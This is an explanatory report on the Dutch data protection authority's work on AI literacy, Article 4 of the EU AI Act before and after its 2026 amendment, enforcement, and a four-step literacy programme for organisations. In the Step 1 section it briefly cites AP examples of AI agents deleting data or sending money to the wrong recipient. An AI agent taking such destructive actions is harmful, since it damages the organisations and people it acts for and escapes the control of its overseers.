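# Insufficient AI literacy in organisations: the Dutch data protection authority and Article 4 of the EU AI Act

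## Why the Dutch regulator treats low AI literacy as a risk

AI literacy (*AI-geletterdheid*) is the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI systems responsibly and to recognise their opportunities, risks and possible harm. Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required organisations to act on their staff's AI literacy since 2 February 2025, though an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 softened that duty. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), began working on AI literacy before the duty took effect. It regards poor understanding of AI among staff as a danger to the people whose data they handle and about whom they make decisions.

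Article 4 applies to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. A software company that sells a tool for sorting CVs is a provider, while a hospital that sorts applicants with it is a deployer, as is a three-person accountancy office with a chatbot subscription. The AP adds in its second guide for organisations, *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025) ("Building further on AI literacy"), that the duty also covers people outside an organisation's staff who use AI systems on its behalf.

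Since January 2023 the AP has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. Most Dutch regulators supervise one sector or one field of law. In its position paper *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (February 2025), the AP describes its task as mapping the risks that cut across sectors and getting the regulators to work together, with particular attention to discrimination, arbitrariness, transparency and manipulation. The background is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The AP gives the scandal as its reason for keeping the tax authority under intensified supervision.

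The AP publishes a risk report (RAN, from its Dutch initials) twice a year. An early edition, *Rapportage algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023), covered algorithms and AI that can affect people, from a single simple algorithm to very complex applications.

### How a gap in understanding becomes harm

The clearest example is an employee who pastes personal data into a public chatbot. In August 2024 the AP issued a warning, *Caution* (2024), after receiving several reports of data breaches that happened this way. A staff member at a general practice had typed patients' medical details into a chatbot, and someone at a telecommunications company had entered a file that included customers' addresses. Most companies behind chatbots store everything users type, so the data end up on their servers, often without the employee realising it. Neither the employee nor the patient knows what happens to the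 data next. Dutch News reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) that, according to the AP, the chatbot company might also have trained its software on the patient data.

Whether entering personal data into a chatbot counts as a data breach depends partly on the employer's rules. A breach is unauthorised or unintended access to personal data. If staff enter personal data into a chatbot in violation of what they agreed with their employer, that is a breach, and in many cases the employer must notify both the AP and the victims. If the employer's policy allows it, it is not a breach but is often still unlawful. To avoid both situations, the AP advises organisations to agree clearly with staff whether they may use chatbots and which data they may enter. It also suggests that organisations arrange with the chatbot's provider that it will not store the input.

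The general practice already had such agreements, and the employee broke them. The AP did not report whether the employee misunderstood where the text would go or knew and took the shortcut anyway. The difference matters for training, because a course can cure ignorance but does much less about haste. The AP's figures also don't show how common the problem is. In *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), the AP counted 39,407 reported breaches for 2025, up from 37,839 the year before. Letters accounted for 25,189 of them. The report has no separate category for chatbots, and its chapter on AI is about criminals who use it for phishing.

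Harm can also arise when staff show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Language models make this more likely because they can give unreliable answers in a very confident tone. In edition 6 of its risk report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the AP noted that some newer models did this less than their predecessors and others did it more.

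An experiment in the same edition shows why a user may have no reason to doubt an AI system's answer. Before the Dutch parliamentary elections of 2025, the AP built voter profiles from the statements in two established voting aids, each matching a party's position, and asked four well-known chatbots for the top three parties to vote for. The chatbots mostly sent left-progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and right-conservative profiles to the PVV, and almost never recommended a centrist party. A voter who saw only one answer could not have seen this distortion, which the AP found by comparing the results for many profiles. The test concerned voters, but a caseworker who sees one recommendation at a time is in much the same position.

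For fraud detection, the AP had already recommended that organisations also check a random sample of cases. It did so in edition 3 of *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), which named discrimination and over-reliance on the algorithm as the two key risks. If investigators find fraud in the random sample about as often as in the cases the algorithm picked out, the algorithm is no better than random selection at finding fraud, however plausible each of its picks looked. Someone in the organisation has to understand this well enough to ask for the sample and to defend the time staff spend on unflagged cases.

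People affected by a decision may want to know the reason for it and have it corrected. Recruitment is a good example of how this can go wrong, because the AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and sets strict requirements for them. The AP found employers who used game-based online assessments for a first selection of candidates, although outsiders could not tell how some of these assessments predicted suitability for a job. A recruiter who does not know what a game measures cannot explain a rejection based on it. With one assessment, the employer saw more detailed results than the candidate did, and candidates can hardly contest results they have not seen.

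The tax authority has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It uses more than a hundred algorithmic selection models, partly to pick tax returns for closer inspection. When the AP examined them in 2025, it found that many choices of selection criteria were based on general experience or had not been recorded. For some models, it was unknown whether a human intervened at all. Human oversight requires people who can notice a system's errors and correct or stop it, and it cannot work if the organisation does not know whether anyone is doing it. These are failures of record-keeping and organisation as much as of individual skill, so training tax inspectors would not be enough to fix them.

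Edition 6 also contains evidence that the gap extends to people who work with risky systems every day. The AP cites a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which found that many people in sectors with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce the risks systematically. Respondents thought of data protection and discrimination but were much less aware of other rights, including those closest to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and no law enforcement body mentioned the presumption of innocence.

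These risks are harder to control when managers do not know which systems their organisation uses. In an AP survey of 85 municipal organisations, many reported low numbers of algorithms and AI systems and were unsure of their estimates. In central government, the public algorithm register is incomplete. Ministries identified 370 algorithms in an inventory for the AI Act, but the register held 199 from ministries and their agencies in July 2025 and 232 that November. Ministries may know about the unregistered systems, since they drew up the inventory themselves, but anyone who relies on the register will not see them all. The AP also expects people to encounter AI agents without seeking them out, because providers are building these programs, which can look things up or operate a computer by themselves, into browsers and operating systems. A list of purchased AI products will not include these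 agents.

### Literacy in the risk reports

The AP first gave AI literacy prominence in edition 3, in the summer of 2024. It defined the term as what people need to know to handle AI systems responsibly, recognise how these systems can affect others, and decide carefully whether to deploy them. It called this knowledge relevant to every citizen. The same edition examined how well elected councils control their municipalities' algorithms, and found that councillors doubted whether they knew enough about AI. In its later position paper, the AP wrote that councillors saw low priority, lack of AI literacy and lack of knowledge of how the systems work as obstacles to oversight. The AP believes that councils therefore overlook the implications for fundamental rights and the political character of choices that seem to be only about office efficiency.

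Local audit offices lacked money as well as knowledge. Fewer than one in ten had investigated algorithms or AI in the preceding five years, although more than half of the 35 offices in the AP's research considered themselves competent to do so.

In February 2025, when Article 4 began to apply, literacy became one of the five parts of edition 4, which the AP summarised in *In het kort* (2025). The AP also proposed a first version of a multi-year action plan for organisations. The government replied on 21 August 2025 in a letter from the interior ministry to the lower house, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The state secretary thanked the AP for the plan and agreed that literacy matters because it lets people look at AI critically in their different roles. The letter lists a digital skills programme for civil servants that explicitly includes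 generative AI, and a basic course at the government's academy for digitalisation. The state secretary also promises a government-wide effort under the national digitalisation strategy. The letter contains no target for how many civil servants should reach what level, and no way to check whether they have.

Edition 5 was published on 15 July 2025. Coverage by PPC Land, a trade news site, focused on plans for a regulatory sandbox, in which providers can test AI systems under supervision, and on delays in technical standards. It did not mention literacy. In edition 6, published in February 2026, the AP pressed the incoming cabinet on the subject, writing that knowledge of AI must be available at every level of government, from the shop floor to the boardroom. It said it was still unclear how the government would secure this and what part supervisors would play. It suggested giving the task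 to the proposed AI competence centre or including it in agreements with the government's academies. It also warned against defining literacy too narrowly, as the ability to innovate, and leaving out responsible use.

### "On track" in society, "heightened attention" in organisations

In each risk report, the AP uses a status table to grade nine aspects of the control of AI in the Netherlands, four of which relate to literacy. The grades run from "on track" through "needs attention" and "needs heightened attention" to "progress insufficient".

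| Aspect | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in, attention to and knowledge of algorithms and AI in Dutch society | On track | On track | On track |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention |
| Registration and transparency | Needs heightened attention | Progress insufficient | Progress insufficient |
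| Governance, risk management and auditing | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention |

Knowledge of AI is listed as on track in the top row, which seems at first to contradict the AP's concern about low AI literacy.

However, the row gives a single grade to three things, only one of which is knowledge. In its note beside the row in edition 6, the AP explains that trust remains fragile but that attention to algorithms and control of risks are developing positively. It does not mention knowledge. The grade also reflects progress, partly measured against the previous edition, so knowledge could be low but rising and still be "on track". The row also covers society at large, and a recruiter may know from the newspaper that chatbots make things up but have no idea what the assessment on the company's own careers page measures.

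The governance row concerns the procedures organisations have set up to determine who decides about a system, who checks it and who may stop it. Public awareness can grow quickly through news coverage, but these procedures take longer to establish, and the AP observes that many smaller organisations lack the capacity to use new technology and organise its control at the same time. Both grades can therefore be right. However, no row measures the literacy of staff, so the top row gives someone judging a literacy programme no evidence that employees already know enough.

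### A missing skill as a risk

Low AI literacy can cause harm only when someone uses an AI system for a task. The employee at the general practice could have spent an entire career without understanding language models, and no patient would have been worse off, if there had been no chatbot to use and no patient data to enter into it.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) calls literacy a core condition for responsible AI because it enables an organisation to judge a system's impact and reduce its risks. The AP wants the approach to take account of the context and the roles in which people work with AI, so no single level of knowledge can be sufficient for a whole organisation. Training is also only one of the available remedies. An employer can block a chatbot, negotiate a contract under which the provider stores nothing, or take the personal data out of the task. The AP already tells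 organisations to take technical measures against phishing because people make mistakes, and nothing suggests that people make fewer mistakes with chatbots.

One objection to the emphasis on literacy is that it shifts a burden from the makers of AI systems to their users. The objection has some merit. In edition 6 the AP criticises chatbot providers for doing too little about known defects. It also expects providers of recruitment systems to show that a system helps select the most suitable candidates and does not discriminate, and to explain how it assessed a particular person. If the provider cannot explain an assessment, even the best-trained recruiter cannot do so, but the recruiter can notice that the explanation is missing and refuse to rely on the score.

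## What Article 4 requires, before and after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 requires providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures that support the development of AI literacy among the people who work with those systems on their behalf. Before this wording took effect on 27 July 2026, organisations had to do what they could to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy. The amendment lowered what an organisation must achieve but did not change the scope of the duty, so organisations covered in 2025 are still covered.

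### Organisations, people and systems covered

An organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the relevant definitions. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the organisation's own use. A hospital that has a software firm build a triage model, then runs it on its own wards under its own name, is therefore both a provider and a deployer, even though it sells nothing. Importers and distributors have no duty under Article 4 in those roles, but a distributor whose staff use a chatbot at work is also a deployer.

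The "other persons" whom the duty covers besides staff can be contractors, service providers or clients, according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025. The Commission expects a contractor's workers to have the skills an employee would need for the same task. If a municipality hires an agency to answer residents' emails with a chatbot, it must include the agency's workers in its plans. Whether a supplier contract needs a literacy clause depends on the system and its risk.

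Technical staff are not exempt either. The Commission would normally regard someone with a degree or experience in AI development as literate, but it advises organisations to check whether that person also knows the risks of the particular system and the legal and ethical issues in using it. The act's definition of AI literacy also mentions people affected by decisions that an AI system helps to make, but Article 4 does not oblige an employer to train its job applicants. The employer does have to consider applicants when deciding what its recruiters should know.

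Article 4 applies to AI systems at every level of risk, as the AP confirmed in the English edition of its second guide, *Building AI literacy* (2025). The Commission applies it to a company whose employees use ChatGPT to translate text or write advertisements, who should at least know that the chatbot can make things up. However, the AI Act does not cover purely personal use, systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or systems used exclusively for military purposes. It also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. The transparency rules cover chatbots that deal directly with people, so a free licence alone does not exempt a customer-service chatbot.

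The duty also excludes simple algorithms that do not meet the act's definition of an AI system, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. In its first guide, *Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid* ("Getting started with AI literacy", February 2025), the AP called literacy desirable for some of these simpler processes as well. This advice is not legally binding, but it is sensible, because a resident wrongly flagged by a fixed scoring rule is no better off than one wrongly flagged by a trained model.

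### The two wordings compared

The old Article 4 was a single sentence. The new one has three paragraphs, and only the first imposes a duty on organisations.

| Element | From 2 February 2025 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Unchanged |
| What they must do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
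| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | Unchanged |
| What they must take into account | Technical knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom the system is used | Unchanged |
| Level for each person | No separate provision | No duty to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
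| Role of governments | None in this article | The Commission and member states must support organisations, especially smaller ones; the Commission must publish practical examples |
| Role of the AI Board, in which member states coordinate the act | None in this article | Must adopt recommendations, including common objectives |

Even before the amendment, Article 4 imposed only a duty of effort. The words "to their best extent" meant that an organisation could answer a complaint by showing that it had done what it reasonably could. But the effort had to aim at a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, which nobody had defined. An organisation that wanted to be sure of complying had to decide how much knowledge was enough and then check whether its people had it.

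The new text no longer requires employers to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy. Suppose a recruiter attends a course on the company's assessment software and afterwards still accepts every score without checking it. Under the old wording, a supervisor could have treated this as a sign that the recruiter's level was insufficient and asked whether the employer had done its best. Under the new wording, the recruiter's failure alone does not count against the employer, and the supervisor has to look at the course.

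The course can still fall short, because the factors an organisation must take into account are the same as before. A general video about language models takes little account of the context or the applicants if the recruiters' software scores how applicants play a game. The employer would struggle to defend that video under the old or the new wording. A measure must also support the *development* of literacy, and it is hard to argue that a course does so if the organisation gave it once in 2025 and never revisited it while replacing all its systems.

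### From a proposal to drop the duty to the final text

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have removed the AI Act's literacy duty for providers and deployers, and instead required the Commission and the member states to encourage them to take literacy measures.

Recital 8, in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, gives the reasons for easing the duty. It says stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every type of organisation, and data indicated that the obligation added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. The recital also says AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and sanctions.

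The argument about burden is plausible for a small firm, though the recital contains no figures. The old article required no certificate, test or special officer, so most of the cost probably came from uncertainty. A company that does not know what "sufficient" means may buy more training than it needs, or pay for advice. The argument about strategic priority is weaker, because the duty is meant for companies that do not already treat literacy as a priority, and those that do lose little by having it.

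In a written consultation, members of the liberal party D66 in the Dutch lower house asked how the cabinet viewed the shift of responsibility from companies to governments, and noted that it had not yet taken a position on the literacy changes (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The AP's second guide had already given one reason to leave the responsibility with companies, which is that organisations that develop or use AI systems are best placed to judge which measures they need. For example, a ministry can publish a good online course without knowing that a particular general practice has started to use a chatbot for referral letters.

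The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and then reached an agreement with the Council, which represents the member states. Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

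The final text keeps a duty on organisations and adds one on governments. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a German learning platform for AI, welcomed this as a pragmatic recalibration, because the article stays in place but employers do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. So far, the new government duty has been of little practical help to organisations. Recital 8 mentions two frameworks that governments could draw on, but one covers citizens' general digital skills and the other covers AI literacy in primary and secondary schools, so neither was written for particular jobs such as recruitment or nursing. Member states presented their work on literacy when the AI Board met on 18 November 2026, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists no recommendations on the subject among the results.

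### What still holds in the AP's guides

Both AP guides date from 2025, and the AP does not appear to have replaced either since the amendment. Someone building a programme can still use them, but should read a few passages differently.

In the first guide, the AP quotes the old Article 4 in full and tells organisations that they must guarantee AI literacy from 2 February 2025. Its advice on setting goals is to determine which knowledge and tools each employee involved needs to reach a "sufficient" level. The second guide begins its explanation of the law with the duty to ensure "sufficient AI literacy", and the action plan in its annex refers to an "adequate" level for each role. These passages no longer describe the law correctly, because an organisation does not breach the amended Article 4 if one employee falls short. They are still useful for planning, since an organisation has to decide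 what its recruiters, for example, should know before it can choose a course for them.

Most of the AP's other guidance still applies under the amended text. Its account of who and what the duty covers matches the new wording, as does its point that no single set of measures suits every organisation. Its advice that literacy needs should rise with the risk of the system still follows from the context an organisation has to consider. The four steps of the action plan do not depend on the word "sufficient", and the AP presented them from the start as a structure and not a checklist.

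The AP goes further than either version of Article 4 by asking that employees who do not work with an AI system know that the organisation uses it, and why. The article covers only people who deal with the operation and use of AI systems. For example, a complaints handler who never uses the recruitment software benefits from knowing that it exists when a rejected applicant calls.

The Commission's guidance is also out of date. Its questions and answers still explain the duty in terms of a sufficient level of AI literacy, and no version adapted to the new article appears to be available. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for telecommunications, energy and other networks, already quotes the amended article in *AI literacy*. It expects organisations to ensure a general understanding of AI, consider their own role and the risks of each system in its context, and keep up with new developments.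 The Commission listed almost the same steps as the minimum under the old wording, which suggests that a programme designed for the 2025 text needs few changes. The German guidance does not bind Dutch supervisors, but they will apply the same article.

### How compliance is judged

The Commission does not require organisations to have a certificate, measure what each employee knows, or set up an AI officer or governance board. They can keep an internal record of their training and other guidance. The lack of a testing requirement was slightly awkward under the old wording, because employers had to work towards a sufficient level of AI literacy without having to check whether anyone had reached it. It fits the amended duty better, because the article no longer refers to that level.

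Organisations can choose the format of their AI literacy measures, but the Commission says that asking staff to read a system's instructions for use may often be ineffective and insufficient. The Commission also runs a public repository with more than 40 examples of literacy initiatives, but it warns in *AI talent, skills and literacy* that replicating them does not create a presumption of compliance. It checks the contributions only for transparency and reliability and does not evaluate them.

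Records of AI literacy measures matter most after an incident. The AP wrote in its second guide that supervisors assessing an incident may take into account that the people involved demonstrably knew too little about AI, for example if poor training or guidance led to the incident. The Commission likewise considers a penalty more likely if there is proof of such an incident. Under the new wording, the Bundesnetzagentur goes further and regards a lack of AI literacy as a possible breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It recommends recording each measure's type, content and length, and who took part.

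An attendance list would cover only the last of these points. An organisation also needs a short note on why it chose a measure for a particular group to show that it took account of context, covering which system the group uses, what can go wrong with it, whom that would affect and what the group already knew. The Bundesnetzagentur asks for decisions that are "plausible and understandable", and a page of reasoning for each group of staff would probably meet that standard better than a folder of certificates.

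Supervisors may ask for the records, and so may someone who suffers harm and blames it on poor AI literacy. That person could sue the organisation under national law. The Commission points out that the AI Act itself creates no right to compensation, so the claimant would have to rely on ordinary liability rules and show that better training would have prevented the harm.

### Fines and Dutch enforcement

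Some press reports mention a fine of up to €15 million for breaching Article 4. Article 99 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not support that figure. It sets three ceilings for organisations, each as an amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover:

- €35 million or 7% for prohibited AI practices;
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of a list of specific duties, including those of deployers of high-risk systems and the transparency rules;
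- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Article 4 is on none of these lists, but Article 99 also instructs member states to lay down penalties for infringements of the act in general, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. A fine for poor AI literacy is therefore possible, but only under national law. The Commission reads the act the same way, and adds that any sanction must be proportionate and take into account how serious the infringement was and whether the organisation acted intentionally or negligently.

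The stricter wording of Article 4 applied for almost eighteen months before the softer wording replaced it. The Commission expected national supervisors to begin enforcing the article about a week later, in early August 2026.

In the Netherlands, enforcement depends on an implementing act that is still a bill. Digital Government's *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026) describes the plan, which was open for public comment until 1 June 2026. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, so that organisations deal with an authority they already know. The AP, with a dedicated AI director, would take the lead where no regulator has been designated, and would coordinate the system jointly with the Digital Infrastructure Inspectorate. The government still has to incorporate the advice of the Council of State, which reviews draft legislation, before it submits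 the bill to the lower house.

The authority that enforces Article 4 would differ by organisation. For many financial institutions it would be the AFM, the Dutch regulator of financial markets. In its assessment of the draft act, *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the AFM lists AI literacy among the obligations it would supervise and notes that the draft also regulates sanctions. The AP would supervise companies without a designated regulator. Members of the conservative-liberal VVD have questioned whether such dispersed supervision can be efficient and uniform. The concern is fairly strong for Article 4, because its requirement is so open that two regulators could easily disagree about whether the same course is good enough.

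The AP's capacity is also an open question. When national supervisors discussed the European proposals on 29 April 2026, the AP's role and capacity were a specific topic, according to a report of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2026). In November, El Boujdaini and Kathmann put forward a motion to list what supervision of the AI Act needs (*Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig*, 2026).

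Article 4 already applies directly to organisations, with or without a Dutch act. The AP can already use its powers under data protection law, for example to investigate a data breach when an employee pastes patient records into a chatbot.

### The stronger duty for high-risk systems

Article 26 of the AI Act places a separate, stricter duty on deployers of high-risk systems. They must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses in *AI Act* include recruitment software, systems that score exams, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

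Article 4 says that organisations need not guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy, but this limits only the duty in that article. Under Article 26, the person assigned to oversee an AI system must be competent to do so. If a hospital puts a recruiter in charge of overseeing its CV-sorting system, and the recruiter cannot tell when the ranking is wrong, the hospital has assigned the wrong person or trained the right one too little, and having offered a course is no defence. The recruiter also needs the authority to set the ranking aside, which training cannot provide. Unlike Article 4, Article 26 is on the list of duties that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

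The AI Omnibus postponed this duty. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), a vendor's guide, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. Until December 2027, the hospital's only duty towards its recruiters under these two articles is therefore the one in Article 4. The hospital would be unwise to train them to the Article 4 standard and start again a year later, because the people who will have to oversee the system are probably already using it.

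## Building a literacy programme in four steps

The AP's plan for building AI literacy has four steps. An organisation identifies its AI systems and the people who work with them, sets goals, carries out measures and evaluates the results. It then repeats the steps, because its systems and staff will have changed. The AP published the plan in its first guide in early 2025. In its second guide, published that October, the AP explained what it expects at each step, based partly on organisations' responses to its call for input.

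### Four preconditions

Before an organisation starts on the steps, its board has to adopt the plan, fund it, make someone responsible for it and set dates for that person to report progress. Without a budget, the person responsible can circulate a reading list but cannot pay for the hours staff spend away from their work. The reporting dates are needed because even a funded plan can otherwise be neglected for a year before anyone notices.

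Work on literacy often starts with one employee who takes an interest in AI and tells colleagues about it. In its second guide, the AP calls this a valuable starting point, but wants management to keep attention on the subject. It also expects board members to know enough about AI to understand its risks and opportunities, and wants literacy to be part of a wider AI strategy. These preconditions are probably missing if nobody knows when the next progress report is due.

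The AP accepts that a small organisation can do less than a large one. In a three-person accountancy office, one partner might write half a page and set aside two mornings a year. ECP's *Break out sessie Get started with AI literacy* (2025), a report on a Dutch conference session, notes that small organisations often adapt more easily, while large ones need a deeper change of culture. Participants were also warned that literacy could be reduced to a tick-box list. The proposed remedy was to involve the board, staff, human resources, suppliers and the works council, which represents employees.

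### Step 1: identify systems, people and present knowledge

This step mainly produces a register with an entry for each AI system, listing its purpose, its risk category under the AI Act, whom its errors could harm, who works with it and what those people know now. The AP suggests starting from the record of processing activities that organisations keep under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This saves work, but the record covers only personal data, so it would not include a lecturer's use of a chatbot to create exercises on the French Revolution.

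In the second guide, the AP added that organisations should ask whether a system's purpose is desirable and how autonomous the system is. The more autonomous it is, the more attention literacy needs. A lecturer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can delete it before class, whereas an AI agent with access to the university's files may already have acted on its mistake. Edition 6 of the AP's risk report gives examples of agents deleting data or transferring money to the wrong recipient. People who work with an agent therefore need to know what it can access, what it can do and how to stop it, preferably before they switch it on. The AP also recommends limiting an agent to one specific task, which makes it easier to monitor and probably leaves staff with less to learn.

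The most likely gap in a register is the chatbots that staff use on their own initiative. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, reported on an MIT study in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts, mostly without telling the IT department. That figure does not show how many workers do this, because it counts companies. A 2026 survey of 6,000 employees by the computer maker Lenovo found that between a fifth and a third of workers use AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Lenovo has a commercial interest in a high number, but even half that share would leave a large gap in a register.

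Some official counts leave out this use on purpose. *Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI* (Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research institute TNO, found 81 generative AI applications in Dutch government. It covers only applications that organisations offer from the top down, and excludes what civil servants use individually. A ministry that copied the list into its register would have a fair picture of its official chatbots but would miss those its staff use on their own.

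An organisation can find AI tools missing from its register by checking network logs or asking staff. Logs do not depend on anyone's honesty, but they do not cover private phones and may miss AI features inside ordinary office software. Staff can report both if they trust that an honest answer will not get them into trouble, so there is good reason to ask anonymously and involve the works council. The register is incomplete if, for example, a quarter of staff say they use a chatbot every week and it lists no chatbots.

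Organisations can also overlook systems because they mislabel them. In March 2026 the AP reported that organisations often describe AI systems as algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). Since Article 4 does not cover simple algorithms, the person who plans the training may never hear about a mislabelled system. It is safer to list every system that helps make decisions about people and classify it afterwards.

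The remaining task is to find out what people already know. The AP recommends a baseline measurement (*nulmeting*) of staff knowledge and skills before any training, so that the organisation can compare later results with it. The AP suggests a survey across the whole organisation. A questionnaire is cheap, reaches everyone and can include the question about unregistered chatbots. But people have to judge themselves, and an employee who has never noticed an error in a system's scores may sincerely report no trouble with them. A test on real tasks avoids this problem but takes much longer to prepare. For most organisations it makes sense to send everyone a short questionnaire and test only the groups whose mistakes could do serious harm. The law does not require individual measurements, so the organisation can report results per group, which may make staff less nervous about the test.

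The AP gives the example of a university where a lecturer prepares teaching material with generative AI and human resources staff use an online assessment that profiles applicants to a prestigious programme. The AP uses this example only to illustrate goal-setting, but this section uses it for all four steps, with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 people apply each year and the assessment gives 5% of them, or 50, the wrong outcome, meaning one that experienced assessors would reverse after reading the whole application. Staff review the outcomes before the letters go out and catch 40% of the errors, or 20, so 30 applicants receive a wrong decision.

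No system displays these percentages, so the university has to estimate them. It can estimate the 5% by having experienced assessors judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, and the 40% by having staff review a set of past cases with planted errors. A reviewer who finds 8 of 20 errors scores 40%, but with so few errors the reviewer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The university should therefore pool all reviewers' results and avoid ranking individual reviewers.

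### Step 2: set goals by risk and role

The AP asks organisations to set concrete, measurable goals and to prioritise the systems with the highest risk. At the university, the admissions staff come first because a wrongly rejected applicant may lose a year or never apply again, whereas a lecturer can correct a false statement the following week.

It helps to write the goals as things people do, because an organisation can then check whether they do them. "Staff are aware of the risks of AI" is a goal that nobody can fail. The university's goals might look like this:

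| Group | What can go wrong | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions staff | The assessment gives an applicant the wrong outcome and nobody notices | Find at least 70% of the errors in a set of test cases; know how to overrule an outcome |
| Lecturers who use generative AI | Students learn something false or one-sided | Check every factual claim in generated material against a source before class |
| Purchasing staff | The university buys a system whose errors it cannot check | Get error rates and an explanation of the scores from the supplier before signing |
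| Complaints handlers | A rejected applicant gets no explanation | Know that the university uses the assessment, why, and who can review an outcome |
| All staff | Personal data end up with a chatbot company | Know which tools they may use and which data they may enter |

The table also shows the limits of giving everyone the same course. A single course is cheap and easy to record, and it reaches people whom the register has missed. It suits the bottom row, since a rule about personal data works only if everybody knows it. It does little for the other rows, where people need to know different things. The AP wants the lecturer to understand how text is generated and that it can contain prejudice and false information, whereas the admissions staff need to know the risks of the assessment and how to use it properly.

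In the second guide, the AP points out that AI developers usually know the technology well but may know less about its ethical consequences. When the budget is limited, it is usually best to give everyone a short course and then train the groups at the top of the risk list separately. Organisations that responded to the AP also wanted to build AI literacy into programmes they already run, such as cybersecurity training. This works for the common rules, but is less suited to practising specific tasks such as reading admission scores.

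Goals can be flawed before anyone has taken a course. They may count activities, such as the number of employees who attend, or require something staff lack the authority or time to do, such as finding errors when they have two minutes for each file.

The university has another reason to do this step carefully, because the AI Act classifies systems for admission to education as high-risk. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the AP told certain organisations to prepare for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which they must carry out before using high-risk systems from December 2027. The act requires this assessment of public bodies and of private organisations that provide public services, among others. It covers whom a system could harm and how people will oversee it, so the university can reuse much of its register and its goals for the assessment.

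### Step 3: carry out the measures

Training works best when it uses material from people's own jobs. The admissions staff could spend an afternoon on past applications, learning what the assessment measures and writing down their own judgement before they see the assessment's outcome. The lecturer could take a page of generated teaching material and trace each claim to a source. Lecturers will probably catch errors more easily in their own field than in neighbouring subjects, where they are most tempted to use a chatbot. The AP also suggests specialist training for people who buy AI systems or make decisions about them.

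Someone has to coordinate the programme. The AP suggests that organisations, especially large ones, appoint an AI officer so that the subject is not neglected because no department is responsible for it. In the second guide, the AP also mentions a centre of expertise or a specialist whom staff can consult, and a working group with members from different departments. An officer gives staff one person to ask and can keep the register up to date. But an officer in a central office does not know how the admissions team reaches its decisions, and staff may start forwarding every doubtful case instead of judging it themselves. A working group knows the daily work better, but its typical failure is that each department assumes another one is updating the register. The university could combine the two by having an officer keep the register and report to the board, while the head of admissions is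 responsible for how well the reviewers do their work.

The board still has a role after it approves the budget. If the admissions staff find that they need ten minutes per file instead of two, the organisation has to hire more reviewers or accept slower decisions, and only management can make that choice.

The AP wants organisations to be open about their use of AI, internally and externally, so that staff and the people concerned can view it critically. The university would tell applicants that an assessment profiles them and how they can ask for a review. Openness also helps the university find errors, because some applicants will complain about ones that the reviewers missed. Internally, the AP gives the example of a company that writes a document called "How do we deal with AI?" and puts it high on every department's agenda. Such a document can fail without anyone noticing. An organisation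 can check whether it works by asking a few employees which data they may enter into a chatbot and comparing their answers with the text.

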